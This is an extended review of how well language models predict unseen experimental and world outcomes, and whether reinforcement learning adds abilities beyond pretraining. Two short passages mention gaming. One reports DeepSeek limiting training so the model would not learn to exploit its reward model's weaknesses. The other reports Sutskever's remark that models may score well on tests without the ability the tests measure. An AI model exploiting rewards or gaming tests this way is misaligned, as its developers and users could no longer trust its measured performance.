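A model can't have copied the result of an experiment that was run after its training data ended. The data may contain specialists' predictions, which the experiment then tests. An exam can't test specialists' predictions this way, because its writers already knew the answers. A model can still predict experimental results well by following the consensus among specialists, if that consensus is usually right.

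### Real and altered abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a test, BrainBench, using the results of scientific papers, which Yudkowsky had named as hard to predict. The task was to pick the real abstract from a pair in which the other version had a different result. The real abstracts were published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the results by, for example, swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases". They kept the background and methods the same, and the new version had to be wrong about the brain without contradicting itself. The neuroscientists made 200 pairs this way, and GPT-4 made another 100.

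For each model, the researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the one the model predicted better, as its choice of the real one. The models generated no text, so temperature played no part. Even a small difference in probability can decide the choice. If a model gives "increases" a probability of 21% and "decreases" 20%, and the rest of the text makes no difference, its choice is "increases".

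On the test, fifteen models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, averaged 81.4% correct, compared with 63.4% for the 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Every model beat the experts' average in all five subfields. The models had no search or tools, and nobody combined their answers. Base models did better than their chat versions, and models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

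The experts had worked in neuroscience for ten years on average, though 69 were doctoral students or more junior. Each judged nine pairs online, and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted to using outside help. Accuracy rose to 66.2% when they counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on a pair. The models were therefore compared with individual neuroscientists answering from memory, often outside their specialty. A panel might have done much better. If experts made independent errors, a majority vote of five would be right 74% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen would be right 86% of the time, which is higher than the models' average. Real experts share some errors, so a real panel would gain less.

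The models may have done better mainly because they drew on more studies. Suppose each earlier study on a question has a 60% chance of pointing to the right result, independently of the others. Someone who remembers three studies and follows the majority is right 65% of the time. With 25 studies, the same rule is right 85% of the time, without any better judgement of each study. In line with this, the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered results, so they must have used the background and methods too. Models and experts also differed in which pairs they found difficult, with a correlation of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

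### Had the models seen the papers?

Some of the abstracts, or earlier drafts of them, could have been in the training data. To check, Luo and colleagues looked for text that a model predicts easily but an ordinary compression program can't shrink much, which is a sign of memorisation. They found this sign in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench abstracts. The check can't rule out that a paper appeared once in the training data. For models whose training data is known, papers inside and outside the data mostly gave similar results. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones had more time to enter the data.

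As a stronger check, Luo and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 from scratch only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, excluding preprints and all the test abstracts.

| Who chose | Correct |
|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | 63.4% |
| Neuroscientists with the most expertise on the pair | 66.2% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, neuroscience papers only | 63% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, neuroscience papers only | 72% |
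| Average of the 15 existing models | 81.4% |

The largest GPT-2 beat the experts after learning only to predict the next token of papers older than the ones in the test, so neither memorised answers nor post-training can explain its score. That score is nine points below the average of the existing models, and the table can't show how much of the difference comes from their size, their broader training data or some leaked abstracts.

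Luo and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B further on about 1.3 billion tokens of the same literature, taken from 100 journals. This improved its performance by 3%, so the model evidently already had most of the ability that BrainBench measures.

Later work has repeated the main result with small models. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the same group trained models on text in reverse order, and these also matched or beat the experts. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience text in either forward or reverse order rivalled or exceeded the experts. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether reverse training makes a model's difficulties less like people's.

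Reverse training makes some sense, because an ideal forecaster would give a text the same total probability in either direction. But a model that works from conclusions back to methods can't be following the experiment as a scientist would. BrainBench may mainly test knowledge of which methods, brain regions and findings go together. The abstracts may also contain hints, since scientists already know the result when they choose what background to mention. The experts saw the same hints, but a model trained on hundreds of thousands of abstracts may be better at using them.

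### Predicting results without two versions to compare

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked for predictions in a way that revealed less about the answers. Specialists took 405 results in physics, biology and chemistry from studies that appeared after March 2025, described each experiment in their own words, and wrote a question about the outcome. Some questions offered three or four options, while others required a number or a written answer. The 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had no web search. They were right between 14% and 26% of the time, so the best models did only slightly better than the experts, who answered questions in their own subfields and were right about 20% of the time.

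The experts in SciPredict judged much better than the models which questions they could answer. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time however feasible they rated a question. But in BrainBench, models were more accurate when the difference in perplexity was larger. The results may differ partly because Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the models' probabilities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate it from 1 to 5. Post-training can also damage calibration, and most of the SciPredict models are chat models.

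Both studies show that models can predict results at least as well as individual experts. The studies differ on the size of the advantage, and SciPredict shows that a model can match experts on a task that both usually get wrong.

### Reading the start of a training run

Training a language model is an experiment with a measured outcome. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 682 real training runs. They showed each forecaster a run's settings, a description, parts of its code and the first 20% of its curve (usually loss, or reward for reinforcement learning), then asked it to predict eight later points on the curve. Each of the 11 language models answered from a single prompt, without tools.

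The simplest forecast is that the curve will stay at its last observed value. Zhao and colleagues score other forecasts against it with

$$S = 1 - R,$$

where $R$ is the forecaster's error divided by the error of that simple forecast, averaged geometrically over runs. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that does no better than repeating the last value scores 0. The other baselines included curve-fitting programs, general forecasters of time series and predictors trained on past runs. The study reports no human comparison, so it can't show whether the models beat experienced researchers.

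| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by individual users | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The first part of a smooth loss curve nearly determines the rest, and knowledge of the experiment adds little. Reward curves are noisier, and there the description and code raised Claude Opus 5's score from 0.33 to 0.43. No forecaster reliably predicted which runs would fail. When a failure was two percent of the budget away, the best models could rate a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four, but none caught half of the failures at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

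Showing GPT-5.6 Sol three complete curves from related runs reduced its error in forecasting loss curves by 39%. In a separate experiment, letting two of the models run code and search the literature helped little and cost 2 to 18 times as much. So the models were limited more by a lack of evidence than by a lack of reasoning time, which fits the idea that they forecast by generalising from similar cases.

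Many of the runs were public, and the models could have seen records of them. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models themselves. In half of them, a code change froze part of the network at some point after the first 20% of training, so the visible curves didn't show its effect. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs. These are weaker evidence than 36 separate successes, because every pair tested the same code change with a different learning rate, schedule or random seed, and knowing that this kind of freezing raises the loss would be enough to get them all right. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116.

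### How outcomes leak into forecasts of world events

The quickest way to test a forecaster on world events is to ask about past events, which is called backtesting. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model whose training data runs into 2024 may recall the answer. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge comes from after a given date.

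A search engine can also leak the outcome, even if it returns only pages dated before it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021, which were supposed to be unknown.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If researchers write questions from later news reports, a company that closed in 2024 will rarely appear in questions about 2025. A question about a company's business in 2025 therefore suggests that the company survived, a clue that a forecaster working in 2024 would not have had.

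Because of such problems, the review *AI forecasting in 2026* doesn't accept backtests as proof that language models match top forecasters. Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid all three problems, though researchers may have to wait months for the answers.

### Models against top forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions whose answers are not yet known. It compares models with a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best models did worse than the superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them.

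The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning and produce the final probability. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also matched the superforecasters. The benchmark allows search, extra training and combined forecasts, so these results measure whole systems rather than models alone.

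"Indistinguishable" means the data didn't show a difference, which is weaker than showing there is none. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with AI systems' answers to later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with people who stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned new human forecasts for autumn 2026.

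Part of the problem is that some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and entrants are given the market's current price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of 527 forecasters had beaten that price, after allowing for the number tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system can therefore do very well on these questions by repeating what the crowd already believes. The other questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, don't have this problem, but they favour a forecaster that can look up a lot of data quickly.

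Metaculus, a forecasting website, pits a team of its professional forecasters, or Pros, against a team of the best bots, which are programs built on language models. Both teams answer the same questions at the same time. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series of scores.

| Season | Score of the bot team |
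|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be significant, although four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. Part of the bots' strength came from combining only the good ones. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so averaging didn't remove the weak bots' errors. As recently as February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems would pass the Pros by mid-2027.

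On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the forecasting website Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimated that it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and all the questions resolved within about four months. The cup also gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which should favour a program that can update its forecasts at any hour.

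The forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. He thinks AI still has worse judgement than people but makes up for it by doing in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The models in BrainBench seem to have had the same advantage, except that here most of the clues come from search instead of training.

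Systems like these provide little evidence of what next-token prediction can do by itself, because they use models that have gone through post-training and look up facts that no training data could contain. However, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary chatbots trail the specialised systems by only about six months.

### From forecasts to new ideas

Forecasting a result is only part of making a discovery. In BrainBench, scientists had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and written down two possible results. A forecaster can also do well while missing the results that matter most. If 80 of 100 experiments turn out as the field expects, someone who always predicts the expected result is right 80% of the time but misses all 20 surprises, from which the field would learn the most. The overall BrainBench scores don't separate surprising results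 from expected ones, so we can't tell from them whether a model would have predicted Marshall and Warren's finding that bacteria cause ulcers.

Luo and colleagues see a related risk, that scientists might drop a study because a model predicts it will fail. That would sometimes save effort, but sometimes the model would be repeating an error in the literature that the study would have exposed.

Forecasts can still help find new ideas if something else proposes them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better and let it search for papers. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time and clearly beat 25 human experts. On unpublished ideas, some of which came from an AI system, it was right 63.6% of the time, so leakage of published results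 is unlikely to explain its accuracy.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 269 ideas that three of the same models had proposed and carried out. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five, correctly predicted whether an idea would help or harm in 82% of cases. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results ($R^2 = 0.49$). Under simple statistical assumptions, choosing the idea it ranked highest would bring $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea. The model read the code but didn't run it. Every model underestimated large effects, so an unusually good idea would tend to look more ordinary than it was. This study had no human comparison group either.

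Decisions outside the laboratory depend on conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. The experts the blog consulted in late 2026 thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how it compared with the average smart person.

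## How much of today's performance comes from prediction and how much from later training?

A forecast, a proof or a program from a leading AI system of 2026 is weak evidence about what next-token prediction can do by itself. Developers also train these systems by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that companies were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he based this on posts on Twitter. The systems also write out long reasoning before they answer, use tools such as search engines, and often get several attempts. When such a system outperforms the people who wrote its training text, any of these additions could be the reason.

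Researchers compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning to separate the effects of prediction from those of later training. They disagree about whether the later training adds abilities or only makes the model use its existing abilities more reliably.

### Rewards for right answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this kind of training in detail. The developers started with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and showed it no worked solutions. Training the model, which they called R1-Zero, repeated these steps:

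1. The model receives a question and an instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer.
2. It writes 16 separate attempts at temperature 1. Each can be up to 32,768 tokens long, and twice that late in training.
3. A program scores the attempts. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the code on a set of test cases. Attempts also earn a reward for the right layout.
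4. The program compares each attempt's score $r_i$ with the scores of the whole group, which gives the attempt's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
5. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable, within limits on how far the model can change at once.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right. Leaving aside the reward for layout, if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

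R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew much longer during training and began to include pauses to recheck earlier steps.

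Training by imitation would penalise a method that no writer had used. When training instead rewards right answers, the reward is the same however the model reached them, so it doesn't favour human methods or human success rates. DeepSeek left out worked solutions for this reason. *DeepSeek-R1* goes too far in claiming that human examples inherently limit a model that imitates them, since the model can surpass its sources by averaging out their errors and combining specialists' knowledge. But rewarding right answers sets no human limit, as long as the answers are checked reliably.

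A program can check an answer without being able to solve the problem. It could reward a model for factoring numbers that no person can factor, because it only has to multiply the proposed factors. But the model would have to produce a correct answer before the program could reward it, and it would almost never do so by guessing.

There is usually no such check for advice or essays. DeepSeek trained a reward model to estimate which of two answers is more helpful, using 66,000 pairs that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could teach the model being trained to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. A reward model can reward only the improvements it recognises, so its ability to judge answers also limits how much training can improve them.

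R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of example conversations, then used reinforcement learning, then had the model imitate selected answers, and then used reinforcement learning again. Even in this well-documented case, both imitation and rewards shaped the finished model.

### Solving a problem at least once

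Suppose a model used to solve a problem once in 100 attempts and now solves it 90 times. It has become far more useful, but it could already find the solution. To distinguish this from a new ability, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ attempts were right, the estimate is

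$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With four right attempts out of 16, pass@2 is 1 − 66/120, or 45%.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second.

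| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 4 | 21% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but someone who can check hundreds of answers and needs only one good one is better off with the base model.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images, typically at tens or hundreds of attempts. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B throughout its training on 2,000 competition problems, using both those problems and 821 others.

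| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After the first 150 steps, the model improved by another 16 points on the problems it was training on but by only three on new ones. Meanwhile, the share of new problems it could solve within 256 attempts kept falling.

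On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base version of a similar model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They conclude that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning.

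The base model could have reached some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. Of six AIME problems they could judge, five had at least one solution with correct reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because the code has to pass a set of tests.

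The evidence is weaker for the claim that base models always solve more problems than trained ones when given enough attempts. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three of the trained models solved slightly more of the new problems than the base model did at 256 attempts. The lead was at most 0.6 points, or about five problems. The clear decline came when they trained a model for longer with one of the six algorithms.

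A model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Contrary to the usual expectation, imitation added something new and reinforcement learning didn't. But DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was partly a product of reinforcement learning.

### Learning from problems the model never solves

If every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, blame this for the lack of new abilities, since the model can't learn from the problems that would teach it most. A 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, mentions a stricter limit, that standard training can't produce an output whose initial probability was exactly zero. A language model normally gives every token some probability,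 however small, so in practice learning depends on whether any attempt succeeds.

Suppose a solution needs three independent ideas, and the model comes up with each one in 1% of its attempts. All three would appear together in one attempt in a million, so a group of 16 attempts would almost never include a success. But about 15% of groups would include at least one attempt with the first idea. If each idea earned partial credit, training could make that idea common, then the next, and eventually the whole solution.

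Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used roughly this method to teach a model to solve puzzles it had failed completely. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, into a small programming language that no model could have seen, and wrote new puzzles for it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that had already been post-trained, solved none of the test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too. The researchers then rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed. The model learned something from this but still produced almost no complete solutions. After they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then quickly improved until it solved the whole family.

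This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than draw out what a model could already do. Even hundreds of attempts by the model before this training would have led us to underestimate what it could learn. In separate experiments, the researchers trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models handled harder versions and new combinations of the tasks they had practised, but did poorly when a task needed a new kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark of mathematical problems, found even less transfer. Models that had learned two skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

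Training on worked examples can also give a model its first successes on a type of problem, which reinforcement learning then makes more frequent. Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for problems that chain four operations on a string of letters. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. Supervised training on such chains raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50%.

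Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two camps. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. An answer counted only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses. On problems of the familiar length, reinforcement learning made single attempts more accurate but didn't raise pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. When they instead used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only occasionally solve, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 points, with gains both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were far too hard was much less effective.

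Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which make up a large part of base models' training data, so their models may have had little room to improve. The Manufactoria puzzles, by contrast, were new. This explanation fits both results, although the word-problem models had only 100 million parameters and a much simpler world to learn.

Other studies agree that much depends on what the model can already do. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters that practised on pairs of linked problems scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% for one that practised on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had practised with, and to build expressions of shapes they hadn't seen. But *Select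 and Improve* (2026) found that models that had learned only one way of reasoning, forward from the facts or backward from the goal, soon stopped improving. Models that had seen both did better, because rewards could teach them which to use on each problem.

### What the latest comparisons add

Nearly all the early evidence for the crossover came from mathematics and code. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in tasks that need a series of actions, such as shopping in a simulated online store. Few web pages record how a program uses tools, so base models might be expected to fail at these tasks. The researchers gave the base models a simple set of instructions and a program that tolerated badly formatted commands. The table shows the results when Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, attempted each shopping task 128 times.

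| Outcome of the 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base model overtook the post-trained one after about three attempts per task. In a much smaller version, with 4 billion parameters, the base model still hadn't overtaken the post-trained one after 128 attempts, which suggests that larger base models have more ability that post-training can remove. Across 14 pairs of models and three sets of tasks, the post-trained model gained less from repeated attempts than the base model in 36 of 42 cases.

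These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models had gone through every stage of post-training, including imitation of chosen answers, which by itself can narrow what a model writes. Oh and colleagues also turned off the post-trained models' long reasoning in the main comparison. That makes the comparison more even but removes one of the main things reinforcement learning is supposed to improve.

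Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where in a solution the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from. Their small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems per attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's most likely next token whenever it differed from the base model's. This replaced only 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about nine tenths of the full gain.

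The trained model started its solutions with "Alright", and just forcing the base model to start the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The word may have led the base model to continue the text as a more careful author would, much like the expert wording discussed earlier, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

So the base model could write most of a good solution if something else made a few of the decisions, which it couldn't make well by itself. When the researchers used its own most likely token at the same points, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Sharpening its probabilities with the method of Karan and Du gave no consistent gain on these problems, although it helped a little on the easier ones in MATH500. Reinforcement learning therefore improves the model by changing only a few tokens, but it does more than lower the temperature.

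Some of the narrowing may come from the training method. According to *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with a standard method could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, while 5.4% became newly solvable. A modified version lost only 2.8% and gained 6.3%. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a method that pushes the model away from wrong answers without pushing it towards right ones. Its lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, up to 512. The standard method had the best accuracy on single attempts but fell below the base model at 512.

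The length of training also matters, though longer training doesn't always help. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. But in another of its experiments, training continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when a lenient grading program ignored the format of the answers. In the run by Yue and colleagues, longer training reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all.

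Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether later training adds new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) gathers the evidence that rewards only sharpen existing skills, while the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the question unresolved. The evidence suggests that on familiar kinds of problems, the usual training with rewards mainly makes a model more reliable. It can add abilities when the problems are just beyond the model's reach, or when partial credit or worked examples help the model get its first successes.

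### Goals, experience and generalization

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, thinks imitation is the wrong foundation. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a model trained to predict what people would say has no goal, so it has no standard for judging one reply better than another. He also argued that it can't learn from experience because it doesn't find out what happened after it acted. David Silver, the AlphaGo researcher, has similar doubts about language models.

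Rewarding right answers addresses part of this objection, because it gives the model a goal other than matching its data and lets it learn from the results of its own attempts. But this learning usually stops when training ends. If a user corrects a chatbot, it may do better for the rest of the conversation, but its parameters stay the same. Developers also choose the tasks that earn rewards, so the model learns from a much narrower range of experience than the world offers.

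Yue and colleagues explain why developers don't skip pretraining. AlphaGo Zero learned Go only from its own games, but a Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{47}$ different ten-token texts, nearly all of them nonsense. Without pretraining, it would practically never write a correct proof and earn its first reward. Pretraining makes it possible to find correct solutions, but it also keeps the model close to those it was already likely to produce. Yue and colleagues suggest that agents might get past this limit by interacting with an environment over many steps, which Silver and Sutton have called the "era of experience".

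Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested whether models need this earlier knowledge. They taught models long problems in one setting, such as a school, and only the simplest problems, if any, in another, such as a zoo, then used reinforcement learning in both. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. When it made up 1%, they could learn to solve even its longest problems. This suggests that reinforcement learning can build a skill that pretraining didn't teach in full, as long as pretraining taught its components.

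Sutskever worries more about how little models learn from the first reward than about where it comes from. In 2023 he suggested that a good enough predictor could work out what an unusually wise person would do. By November 2025, he was stressing that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He and Patel agreed that another student who also did well, after only 100 hours of practice, would probably have the better career.

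Sutskever had noticed that a model that did very well on difficult tests might still fix a bug by introducing another, then fix that one by bringing back the first. One possible reason is that developers design their reinforcement learning tasks with the published tests in mind, so a model could score highly on a test without having the broader ability that the test is meant to measure. Sutskever also pointed out that a model doing a long task learns nothing until it submits a solution, whereas a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He expects that training models to judge their progress along the way would speed up learning, but he doesn't think it would solve the deeper problem.

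Sutskever's two positions are compatible, because the first was about what a sufficiently good predictor could infer and the second is about how well existing models apply what they have learned. The poor transfer in *OMEGA* supports the second, although Sutskever offered mostly analogies and anecdotes for it. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach, so he also has an interest in the claim that the current one falls short.

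### Giving credit for a new result

Suppose an AI system proves a theorem that nobody had proved before. The the proof can't have been in the training data, but that doesn't tell us which part of the system was responsible for it. Pretraining probably supplied the definitions and techniques. Reinforcement learning may have taught the system to check its work and abandon bad ideas. The system may also have succeeded mainly because it could try many times.

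Repeated attempts work especially well in mathematics, because a program can check a proof written in a formal language. If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts. The same model would be useless to someone who asked once and couldn't check the answer. A report of a solved problem is therefore much more informative if it gives the number of attempts and the number of similar problems the system failed to solve. Oh and colleagues suggest that a large base model may be the better choice for open problems, if there is a good way to check its many answers.

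The Manufactoria experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of later training. The puzzles were new, the model solved none of them at first, and ordinary rewards didn't help, so the staged rewards clearly made the difference. But the model also had to be able to read instructions and write programs, abilities that came mostly from earlier training. For R1-Zero, the accuracy figures show how much each stage improved results on single attempts and then with voting, but not how many of the AIME problems the base model could have solved in 256 attempts.

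The term "base model" has become less clear. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model still predicts the next token, but on text chosen to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Some abilities that seem to come from ordinary text may come from this stage. In experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone with the same computing power.

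The direct test would be to give a base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts as the finished system. Outsiders can run this test on open models such as Qwen and Gemma, but not on the leading commercial systems, whose developers don't release the base versions.
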